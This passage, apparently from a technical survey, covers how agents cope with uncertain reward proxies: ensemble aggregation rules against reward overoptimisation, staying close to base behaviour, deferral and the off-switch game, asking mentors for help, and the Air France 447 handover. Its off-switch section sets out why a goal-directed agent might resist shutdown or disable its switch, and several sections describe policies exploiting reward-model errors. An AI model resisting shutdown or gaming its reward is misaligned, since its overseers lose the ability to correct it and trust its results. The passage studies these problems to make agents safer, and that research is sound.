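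He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, used a simplified driving task with six features. Their system suggests new traffic scenes that would help it narrow down the true goal. The current reward often fails in these scenes, and the designer revises it to suit them. In a study with 14 robotics experts, rewards designed this way led to fewer violations, such as collisions, than rewards designed with scenes the system picked at random or by difficulty.

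The amount of computation grows quickly because the system must plan for every sampled goal in every scene it considers. With 1,000 goals and 100 scenes, it would have to solve 100,000 planning problems per round. He and Dragan consider it intractable to simply run reinforcement learning inside this loop, so the method is hard to combine with agents that need long training.

Developers can also change the training to emphasise situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents trained to minimise their largest shortfall, across all situations, from the best possible result. They were less likely to learn the wrong goal than agents trained to maximise average reward, but they still sometimes did.

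The largest jump in scale came from a related approach that infers the goal from a person's actions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help someone build a house in a game based on Minecraft without telling it what the house should look like. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier work of this kind used around ten or fewer. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and a search procedure plans from these predictions, so the assistant never has to list all the goals.

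The assistant cut a simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158, while the share of the house they completed rose from 71 to 80 per cent. A standard reinforcement learning method gave almost no help. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

Some of this help is like making the dough. After a player outlines a house, the assistant can dig out the foundation while knowing little about the finished design. It would need to know much more about the design to add decorations.

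However, the assistant did not have to reconcile conflicting rewards, and it learned what people might want to build from a dataset of houses. It also relied on a model of how people act. If that model is wrong, the assistant may misread a player's actions and become confident about the wrong house.

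## Conservative aggregation

An agent that can't tell which of its proxies is right can still choose an action by combining their scores. A conservative rule for combining them counts disagreement against an action. The baker's rule is strict, because she waits until even the least favourable sign indicates that the loaf is ready.

### Three rules

Researchers mostly compare three rules:

- The **mean** is the average of the proxies' scores. It isn't conservative, because it ignores how far apart the scores are.
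- The **minimum** is the lowest score that any proxy gives the action.
- The **penalised mean** is the mean minus λ times the variance. The variance is the average squared distance between the scores and their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement costs.

In the running example, all three proxies score option A at 6, while option B scores 9, 9 and 2.

| | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Penalised mean, λ = 0.05 | Penalised mean, λ = 0.1 |
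|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6 | **6** | 0 | 6 | **6** |
| Option B | **6.67** | 2 | 10.9 | **6.12** | 5.58 |

An agent that uses the mean picks B, and one that uses the minimum picks A. With the penalised mean, the agent switches from B to A once λ exceeds about 0.061, which is B's lead of 0.67 divided by its variance of 10.9. None of the rules helps with option C, whose three scores of 9 share an error.

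### One formula for all three

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that links these rules. Suppose the agent starts by giving each proxy's score equal weight. An imaginary adversary then moves weight towards the low scores to make the action look bad, but pays a price for doing so. The price is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights has moved from another. The action's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

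min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) }

Here p is the original set of weights, Q is the adversary's, and E_Q[r] is the average score under Q. The adversary does best by multiplying each original weight by exp(−r/β) and rescaling the results to add to one. With these weights, the log of Q/p for a score r is −r/β − log E[exp(−r/β)], where E is the average under the original weights. The KL divergence is the average of that log under Q. Multiplying it by β and adding E_Q[r] cancels the terms in r and leaves

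−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

A scores 6 at every β because its scores are all the same. When β is 10, the adversary raises the weight on B's score of 2 from a third to a half. This lowers B's average to 5.49, but the penalty for moving the weight adds 0.60, so B scores 6.09 and the agent chooses it. When β is 1, the penalty for moving weight is much smaller, so the adversary puts almost all of it on the 2, and B scores 3.10. The agent switches from B to A when β falls below about 8.7.

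| β | Score of B by the formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 6.67 (the mean) | 6.67 |
| 100 | 6.61 | 6.61 |
| 10 | 6.09 | 6.12 |
| 5 | 5.49 | 5.58 |
| 1 | 3.10 | 1.22 |
| Close to 0 | 2 (the minimum) | No lower limit |

The last column is the penalised mean with λ = 1/(2β), which equals the formula exactly if the possible scores follow a bell curve. B's scores don't, so the two columns differ more as β shrinks. At β = 1, B's penalised mean is 1.22, which is lower than any proxy's score. An agent using it would prefer to B an option that all three proxies scored at 2, even though no proxy ranks that option above B.

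### What the rules assume about errors

The mean works well when the proxies are about as likely to overrate an action as to underrate it, because their errors then tend to cancel. If one proxy badly overrates an action, some of its error stays in the mean, and the agent may exploit that error.

Scoring an action by its minimum across proxies prevents the agent from overrating it as long as at least one proxy doesn't, however much the others do. When errors are ordinary noise, though, the minimum is noisier than the average. If five proxies have independent, normally distributed errors with equal spread, the minimum is about as noisy as the average of only 2.2 of them.

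The penalised mean treats the variance as a full description of the agent's uncertainty, as it would be for a bell curve. But B's scores look more like two competing answers than one noisy answer. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this rule as the default for small ensembles, because an agent can learn little from a few scores beyond the distribution's average and spread. Even the spread is hard to estimate. By their formula, the typical error in the estimated variance is 71 per cent with five proxies and 100 per cent with three.

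Uncertainty alone doesn't require caution. The same paper derives a mirror-image formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument with no adversary. This formula raises an action's score when proxies disagree about it, and gives B a score of 7.16 at β = 10. The reason to lower the score instead is that search tends to find the actions that proxies overrate.

### Tests on language models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) was the first study of these rules in language-model training. The researchers needed a measurable true goal, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It compared pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on the resulting labels. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, which differed only in their random seeds. People often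 disagree about which answer is better, so the researchers also ran a version with 25 per cent of the labels reversed.

The first experiments used best-of-n selection, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With accurate verdicts, all three rules improved the final true score by about 30 per cent over the average single reward model, and none led to overoptimisation. With the reversed verdicts, the improvement was about 75 per cent, but the true score eventually fell as n grew under the mean, though not under the two conservative rules.

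In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Coste and colleagues stopped it by also adding a small penalty for moving away from the language model's original behaviour, with no notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty 20 times as large, and performance suffered. The rules also affected which answers the language model learned to write. With reversed verdicts, the variance among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20 per cent during training on the penalised mean.

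**Later work confirmed that ensembles help, but found less benefit from the conservative rules.** Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human judgements instead of labels from a larger model. The differences between rules were generally small, though the mean was usually best or close to it and the minimum was worst overall. The conservative rules did slightly better only on Reddit summaries with smaller reward models, where the researchers suggest variance may have been a bigger problem.

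In Afrin and Shihab's test on maths problems, no rule clearly beat the plain mean. The minimum and the penalised mean each solved only one more problem than the mean did, and both of these conservative rules overstated the quality of the chosen solution by more than the mean did.

These results fit together if the benefit of caution depends on the kind of error. Coste and colleagues saw the clearest benefit when they corrupted a quarter of the training labels and searched through thousands of answers. With better reward models or a shorter search, there may be fewer large errors confined to one model for a conservative rule to catch. Such a rule can't catch errors that all the models share.

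### One broken proxy can veto every good action

Suppose the third proxy is stuck at 2 and the other two are accurate. Every action worth 2 or more has a minimum of 2, so the agent can't tell a good action from a mediocre one. The mean still ranks the actions correctly, because the stuck proxy adds the same amount to each.

The penalised mean, which subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean, can do even worse than the minimum. Suppose two proxies score every action at its true worth and a third always gives 2. The minimum rates an action worth 5 and an action worth 9 equally, at 2. With λ = 0.5, the penalised mean gives the first action 3.0 and the second only 1.2, so the agent would reject the better action because the working proxies rated it highly.

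One remedy, used by Eisenstein and colleagues, is to subtract the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) instead of the variance. The action worth 5 then scores 2.6 and the one worth 9 scores 3.4, so the order is right again. The penalty still grows with x, but no longer with its square.

The agent could also use the median or the second-lowest score, so that one stuck proxy among three can't determine the result. But both rules give B a score of 9, so if only the third proxy works, they ignore the one correct warning. The agent has to decide how many low scores are enough to reject an action, based on whether false alarms or shared mistakes are more likely.

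### Unequal scales

Suppose the first proxy reports scores from 0 to 1, while the other two use 0 to 10. Option A scores 0.6, 6 and 6, and option B scores 0.9, 9 and 2. The first proxy gives the lowest score for both options, so it alone sets the minimum, and the agent picks B. With the mean, a proxy on a larger scale can dominate instead. If the third proxy reports scores out of 100 and the other two use 0 to 10, A averages 24 and B averages 12.7, so the agent picks A. In both cases the proxies contain the same information as before the change of scale, but one of them now determines the choice.

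The size of the penalty also depends on the scale. If all three proxies use a scale from 0 to 1 instead, B's lead over A shrinks tenfold but its variance shrinks a hundredfold, so the agent switches to A at λ = 0.61 rather than 0.061. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, but a value that suits one ensemble may be far too high or too low for another.

Afrin and Shihab put proxies on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by its spread, both measured on a set of actions not used in the search. They warn that converting scores to ranks isn't enough to justify adding them. If a step from 2 to 3 doesn't mean as much as one from 8 to 9, the conversion has to be learned from examples with a shared measure of quality. A scale set on ordinary actions may also be wrong for the unusual ones that a search finds.

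### The choice of zero

A conservative rule can give different answers depending on where each proxy's scale starts. The appendix to "Inverse Reward Design" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) describes this problem. Rewards are relative, so an agent that plans for the worst case has to compare each option with a reference point.

Suppose the agent measures B's scores relative to A's. B then scores +3, +3 and −4, and A scores 0 on every proxy. B's worst score is −4, so the agent picks A. If it measures A's scores relative to B's, A scores −3, −3 and +4, and B scores 0 on every proxy. A's worst score is −3, so the agent picks B. The agent picks the reference option both times, and in general, an agent using this rule leaves the reference option only for one that every proxy scores higher. The mean avoids the problem because B's average lead is 0.67 whichever option is the reference.

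A reward model's zero point can shift unnoticed from one prompt to another, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that such shifts make the minimum and median meaningless. If the third proxy in the running example adds 10 to both options, A scores 6, 6 and 16, and B scores 9, 9 and 12, so the minimum now picks B instead of A. They add a training term that pushes the two scores in each compared pair to sum to about zero, which gives the reward models a similar zero point.

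That prevents accidental shifts but doesn't settle what the agent should compare its options with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points in Lavaland:

- **The starting position.** If the agent is very uncertain, it tends to stay where it is.
- **Average behaviour in training.** If the agent is very uncertain, it tries to reproduce the kind of result it would have had there.
- **The other available routes.** The agent looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate goal.

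Setting the zero to average training behaviour worked best. The researchers think this was because the test maps were similar to the training map, and they expect the best choice to vary. The zero determines what the agent does when it is unsure, and staying put is sensible for a robot on a dirt path but could be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

### Good surprises

Caution makes an agent avoid unfamiliar good options along with bad ones, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of the pot of gold. Ranking options by their minimum score is especially prone to this because it ignores how many proxies or candidate goals give an option a low score. Suppose an agent considers 100 equally likely goals. An unfamiliar option is worth 30 under 99 of them and 5 under the other, while option A is worth 6 under all of them. An agent using the minimum picks A, which avoids a 1 per cent chance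 of losing one point but gives up a 99 per cent chance of gaining 24.

With β = 1, the formula gives the unfamiliar option a score of about 9.6, so the agent takes it. The formula's score can be as much as β log N above the lowest of N scores, so a single low score counts for less as the number of goals grows. With the minimum, adding proxies makes the agent more cautious. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.2 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 too low. This does no harm if every action's score falls by the same amount, but proxies often disagree more about unfamiliar actions, so their scores fall the most.

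An agent that always avoids unfamiliar options never collects the evidence that would show some of them to be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that solving this will require follow-up questions to the designer.

### One worst case or many

An agent that makes many decisions can apply the minimum to each one separately or to its behaviour as a whole. Suppose it answers two prompts and has two proxies. One way of answering scores 9 on the first prompt and 1 on the second under the first proxy, and 1 and 9 under the second proxy. A duller way scores 4 on both prompts under both proxies. If the agent takes the minimum for each answer, the first way averages 1, so the agent chooses the duller way. But the first way averages 5 under each proxy, so if only one proxy is right, the first way is better whichever one it is. By taking the minimum for each answer, the agent assumes that a different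 proxy is right about each one.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure uncertainty with one reward model by considering other weights for its last layer that are consistent with its training data. These weights give a wide range of scores to answers unlike those in the data, so the measure can signal uncertainty without a second proxy, which ensemble disagreement requires. Their method looks for a single worst-case reward function across all the answers, and they prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each answer individually.

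The method also compares each answer with a reference answer, such as one that people rated highly. This gives the worst case a zero point and helps keep training from becoming too cautious.

They compared the resulting language model with one trained using the same measure of uncertainty but with penalties on individual answers. GPT-4 and human judges, combined, preferred the new method's summaries 67 per cent of the time and the other model's 30 per cent of the time. On general conversations, the figures were 36 and 24.5 per cent, and the rest were ties. Much of the advantage on summaries may come from the reference answers. The method beat a version without reference answers by 74 per cent to 17, but its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reference answers was smaller, at 55 per cent to 39.

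Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the opposite in Lavaland, where planning for a separate worst case at each step was substantially more robust. They suggest this was because their robot had only a random sample of candidate goals. A single worst case required one sampled goal that was pessimistic about every terrain at once, whereas a separate worst case at each step could combine one goal that penalised lava with different goals for the other terrains. Zhang and colleagues could calculate the worst case directly, so they didn't depend on a lucky sample. Considering behaviour as a whole avoids needless caution, but it protects against bad behaviour only if the candidates include the goal under which that behaviour would be bad.

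### Staying close to familiar behaviour

An agent can also be cautious by staying near the behaviour for which its proxy was a good guide. This needs only one proxy and doesn't depend on disagreement, so it can guard against actions like option C if they were rare in ordinary behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true result. Suppose the proxy has correlation r with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. For any new policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

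true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy. χ², or chi-squared, measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the base behaviour. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio, which is its share of the new behaviour divided by its share of the base behaviour. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new behaviour, minus 1. If the new policy always does something that the base policy does 16 per cent of the time, χ² is 1/0.16 − 1, or 5.25.

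We can apply this to Wahi's example of a system with five possible outputs, where the proxy has a correlation of 0.93 with the true value. An ordinary output is worth 0.31 on average.

| New policy | χ² | Proxy gain | Deduction | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always return c | 5.25 | 1.52 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Always return d | 27.6 | 1.89 | 1.94 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
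| Always return e | 199 | 2.13 | 5.20 | −0.81 | 0.10 |

Option e scores highest on the proxy alone. After the deduction, c scores highest and is the only one of the three guaranteed to improve on ordinary outputs. Option d is also a small improvement, but the guarantee is too pessimistic to show it.

Developers already use a similar penalty when they train language models, but it usually compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that small changes to each action can add up in longer tasks. In their simulation of diabetes care, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore penalise changes in the situations an agent reaches as well as in its actions. They prefer χ² to KL divergence because χ² rises much faster for behaviour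 that was very rare under the base policy.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Stay close in actions (KL) | Stay close in situations and actions (χ²) | Train on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
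| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not tested |

For the chatbot, staying close in actions is the same as staying close in situations and actions, so the last comparison is only between KL and χ². Staying close prevented the collapse in all four tasks, but in the pandemic task the agent gained little over the base policy and remained far from what was possible. The results for each method use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who couldn't measure the true reward would have to guess the right strength or estimate it from the correlation.

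Liu and colleagues combine this idea with the minimum by training an agent for the worst true reward that has an assumed correlation with the proxy. Their agent had the highest expected worst-case return of the methods they compared. However, as they lowered the correlation, the methods' average results became more alike and more variable, so caution can't make up for a proxy that contains little information about the goal.

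### A result that points the other way

A cautious start may not keep an agent safe. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that language models that had stayed closer to their original behaviour in early training were easier to lead astray later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on AI-generated preference judgements at three levels of caution. They then trained each version on the average score of three reward models, and measured its true performance by its accuracy on school maths problems.

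Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the proxy reward, relative to its starting value, exceeded the true reward. It came to 31.1 for the least cautious model, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious. They propose that caution makes a model's answers less varied, which makes the model more likely to exploit the reward models' mistakes.

The evidence for this is weak. The reported perfect rank correlation comes from only three settings, and three unrelated numbers would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The setting for caution in early training also changed the strength of a penalty in later training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a cautious start.

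The paper's plots also fit poorly with its summary. The gap between proxy and true reward was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means the true reward was ahead. The damage measure ignores those periods. The least cautious model had the most erratic gap, which fell as low as minus three million. Since the calculation divides each reward by its starting value, a gap that large suggests one starting value was close to zero.

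The proposed explanation has problems too. The three models' answers were almost equally varied before the later training, and the most cautious model's became slightly more varied during it. The paper states that more caution should reduce variety, but the proof in its appendix derives the reverse. The reward models' scores did differ more on the cautious models' answers, with an average spread of 2.09 for the most cautious model and 1.80 for the least. This difference could be worth testing with more settings and repeated runs, while keeping the later penalty fixed.

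## Deferral: handing over the decision

An agent can defer to a supervisor or to a preset fallback. A supervisor, such as the person a coding agent flags a task for, has to be available and choose well. A fallback, such as turning the Gothenburg railway signals red, requires no judgement at the time, but it has to be safe in whatever situation the agent is in.

### The off-switch argument

An agent with a goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes conditions that instead give it a reason to allow this. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth zero.

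The argument has four premises:

1. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human.
2. It doesn't know whether U is positive or negative.
3. The human does know, and presses the switch exactly when U is negative.
4. Waiting costs nothing.

If the robot acts at once, it gets the average of all the possible values of U. If it waits, it keeps the good outcomes and gets zero instead of the bad ones. Its gain over the better of the other two moves is the smaller of

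P(U > 0) × (average U when positive) and P(U < 0) × (average loss when negative).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both signs are possible. The same reasoning explains why free information never hurts someone who uses it well.

In the running example, option A can stand in for switching off. Suppose the agent puts the chance that B is bad at 3/7, which makes A and B equal on average. A supervisor who always chooses correctly gains three points over A whenever B is good, for an average gain of 12/7, or about 1.7 points.

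The agent gains from deferring only because the supervisor's choice correlates with B's true value. If she tossed a coin, the agent would get the average of A and B, which can't exceed the better of the two.

### How good the supervisor has to be

Real supervisors make mistakes. If she chooses correctly with probability p, whether B is good or bad, handing over is worth

(4/7)[9p + 6(1 − p)] + (3/7)[6p + 2(1 − p)] = (30 + 24p)/7.

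A is worth 6, so if we ignore the time and effort of handing over, doing so is better only if she is right more than half the time. If the time or effort lowers the value of handing over by one point, she has to be right more than 79 per cent of the time.

The requirement also rises as the agent becomes surer of its own choice.

| Agent's estimate that B is bad | Best choice without help | Accuracy the supervisor needs |
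|---|---|---|
| 1% | B | 99% |
| 10% | B | 87% |
| 25% | B | 69% |
| 43% (3/7) | A or B | 50% |
| 80% | A | 84% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer her an off switch.

They also analyse a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She approves an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting is

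σ²S − |μ|C.

S is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with U, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 5, and β is also 5. She would then approve an action worth exactly 5 only 73 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U has a standard deviation of 1, it loses about 1.3 points on average by waiting for her decision. If the standard deviation is 10, it gains about 1.0. So this robot benefits from deferring to an error-prone human only when it is uncertain enough about U.

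### When the agent is wrong about its own uncertainty

These calculations use the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Option C scored 9 on all three proxies but may be worth only 1. Because the proxies agree, the agent may put the chance of a shared error at 1 per cent. It will then hand over the decision about C only to a supervisor it thinks is right more than 98 per cent of the time. If the true chance is three in eight, deferring to a supervisor who is right 90 per cent of the time would have added 1.5 points.

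Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants can help, but also makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the argument applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve the human's goal, and nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is doing so. An agent that has learned the wrong goal and is certain of it has no reason to defer to the human.

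The human may also lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the agent can always defer without loss if it sees only a garbled version of what the human sees. Otherwise, the agent may do better by acting alone, and giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this by building deference into the agent's values, and proves that a small set of such values is enough in a version of this game.

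In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. An agent with several proxies has other sources, and the paper notes that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it can from them, and then decide for itself.

### Learning from a mentor

The off-switch game covers a single decision. An agent that makes many decisions must also decide how often to ask for help, and it can't learn by trial and error if one error could be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that faces T rounds. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or lets a mentor choose the action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every round. The agent's regret is the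 product the mentor would have achieved minus the agent's own.

This standard is strict because an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per round has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and less than a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving 10,000.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks go to zero as T grows, under these assumptions:

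- Experience carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two.
- The mentor's way of choosing belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. For some classes, the situations must also be somewhat random.
- The mentor is always available, answers before the agent acts, and doesn't change how she chooses.

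The first assumption alone isn't enough. The paper's impossibility proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in another. If there are far more sections than questions the agent can ask, it has to guess in most of them. Its worst-case regret then approaches 1, meaning that catastrophe is nearly certain where the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

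The agent in the positive result mostly follows a policy, which it updates by asking the mentor at random times. It also asks before taking an action if its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. It never needs to observe a payoff.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each situation, then after T rounds the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on how often the agent asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving the bound on asking takes about 64 times as many rounds when n is 1, and about four trillion times as many when n is 10. These bounds cover the worst case, so an agent in an easier environment could need far less help. The agent also learns only to match the mentor, so if she is reckless, it can have no regret and still cause a catastrophe.

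Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where they can't undo some actions. In their example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, it can't tell which is which. With a mentor and similar assumptions, an agent's average shortfall per round goes to zero.

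### An agent with no conflict to notice

Both guarantees depend on the agent recognising unfamiliar situations. Trinh and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a running and jumping game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour. When they put the coin in random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall.

The researchers trained a second agent on the new levels and used it as the expert. It took over for one step whenever the first agent asked for help. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin when the methods asked for help at the same rate.

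Five of the methods made the agent ask for help when its choice of action looked uncertain, for example when even its most likely action had an unusually low probability. With all five, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked rarely. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall and hardly ever when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It may have become uncertain only when it reached the wall and the level didn't end as usual.

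The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, applied either to the screen or to the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better, especially with the internal representation. However, an agent that asked at random did better than the five uncertainty methods and about as well as the detector. They suspect random requests helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

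To find out how much better the timing could be, they trained two controllers directly on the new levels to decide when to call the expert. Both reached the coin far more often than any other method, and more often than the expert alone. The controller that saw the screen called the expert on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation called on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it. This second controller called the expert mostly near ledges, where the coin often happened to be.

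This suggests that the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin. If so, the agent had learned only "go right" and couldn't detect a conflict with "reach the coin". An agent can defer over a disagreement between two proxies only if it has learned both.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments, including mazes, other video games and robot manipulation, with a penalty for using help. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Among controllers trained with access to the test conditions, those that saw the raw observations did better in 15 environments than those using only the agent's internal features or action probabilities.

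Random requests also let the supervisor see some cases where the proxies agree. An agent that hands over decisions only when its proxies disagree will never hand over option C. If it also hands over 5 per cent of its decisions at random, about one in 20 cases like C will reach the supervisor.

The experts in these experiments were programs, which don't get tired or annoyed. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studies human operators who guide a robot through places such as tunnels. If the robot asks too late, it may fail beyond recovery, and if it asks too often, operators may start to ignore it. The quality of their help also varies.

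Jiang and colleagues used data from 134 simulated missions to train a robot to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help. They compared this with fixed rules, such as asking when the robot has moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. In simulation and in a user study, the trained robot explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts.

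### Air France 447

A supervisor's accuracy also depends on how the agent hands over the decision. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight computers detected inconsistent readings, disconnected the autopilot, and switched to a mode without stall protection. This left two co-pilots in control while the captain was resting.

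The computers displayed messages about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not about the cause, which was that the airspeeds disagreed. Within about ten seconds, one of the two co-pilots said that they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They had no high-altitude training in that procedure or in flying by hand. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

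Other signals added to the confusion. The steering guidance bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and BEA thinks they may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When he later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

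The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he hadn't seen how the problem began and didn't identify the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

The left-hand display showed the wrong airspeed for only 29 seconds and the right-hand display for at most 61, but the stall warning was already sounding by the time the displayed speeds agreed again. BEA concluded that the safety model had relied on crews to control the flight path and diagnose the fault quickly, which a surprised crew may be unable to do. The pilots' general skill was therefore a poor predictor of how well they would decide after this handover. A message stating that the airspeed readings disagreed might have helped them.

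### When a fallback is safe

The procedure the crew missed was itself a fallback. It told pilots to set the aircraft's pitch and thrust as a precaution, which they can do without knowing the airspeed. Stopping is a good fallback for a train, but an airliner in flight can't stop. A fallback has to meet several conditions:

- It is safe from the agent's current situation, as well as from the one its designer had in mind.
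- The agent can complete it in the time left.
- It doesn't rely on the proxies in dispute.
- It leaves someone able to take over or resume the task later.

The revised MCAS software on the 737 MAX comes close to meeting all four conditions, because it only has to switch itself off and pilots can fly without it. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may fail the first condition. An agent that pauses before an irreversible step also fails it if waiting does harm.

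Formal guarantees of safety without outside help require even more. Plaut and colleagues describe two methods that guarantee an agent will stay within safety limits it doesn't know at the start. Both assume that the agent already has a policy that meets those limits with room to spare, that someone resets it periodically, and that it can observe how unsafe each step was. If the proxies disagree about safety, the last assumption doesn't hold.

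A fallback can also give a supervisor time to respond. If she needs 30 seconds to understand a problem that will become irreparable in 20, a handover alone comes too late. A delivery robot could first stop at the side of the path and then call her. Without a safe fallback, the agent has to call earlier, on weaker signs of trouble, so it will raise more false alarms.

### A supervisor who shares the proxies' error

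The requirement that the supervisor be right more than half the time applies if she is equally accurate whether B is good or bad. But whatever fooled the first two proxies may fool her too. With the chance that B is bad still at 3/7, handing over then beats taking A only if her accuracy when B is good plus her accuracy when B is bad exceeds 100 per cent.

Suppose she is right 90 per cent of the time when B is good but only 5 per cent of the time when it is bad. She is right in about 54 per cent of cases overall, but handing over is worth 5.9 points, less than the 6 points from A, because she usually approves B even when it is bad.

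This is a particular risk when the proxies are reward models trained on the supervisor's own judgements, or when the supervisor is another language model with similar training. A developer can check for this by testing the supervisor on past cases where the right choice later became clear, and measuring accuracy separately for good and bad options. The test will reveal a shared error only if the error occurs in some of those cases.

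## Asking questions when proxies disagree

Asking a question can be more useful than deferring. A deferral settles one decision, but the agent can reuse an answer whenever the same conflict comes up. However, the agent has to work out what to ask and whether the answer would be worth the trouble.

### Query by committee

Suppose a loaf is cooked once its centre reaches a certain temperature, and an apprentice wants to find that temperature to within a tenth of a degree. It could be anywhere from 0 to 100 degrees, so he has 1,000 candidates. He can ask the baker to judge a loaf at any temperature he likes. At 50 degrees, half the candidates predict "cooked" and half predict "raw", so either answer rules out half of them. He then asks about the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Ten answers are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If he picked temperatures at random, the remaining candidates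 would soon agree on most of his questions, and he would need about 2,000 questions to narrow the range as far.

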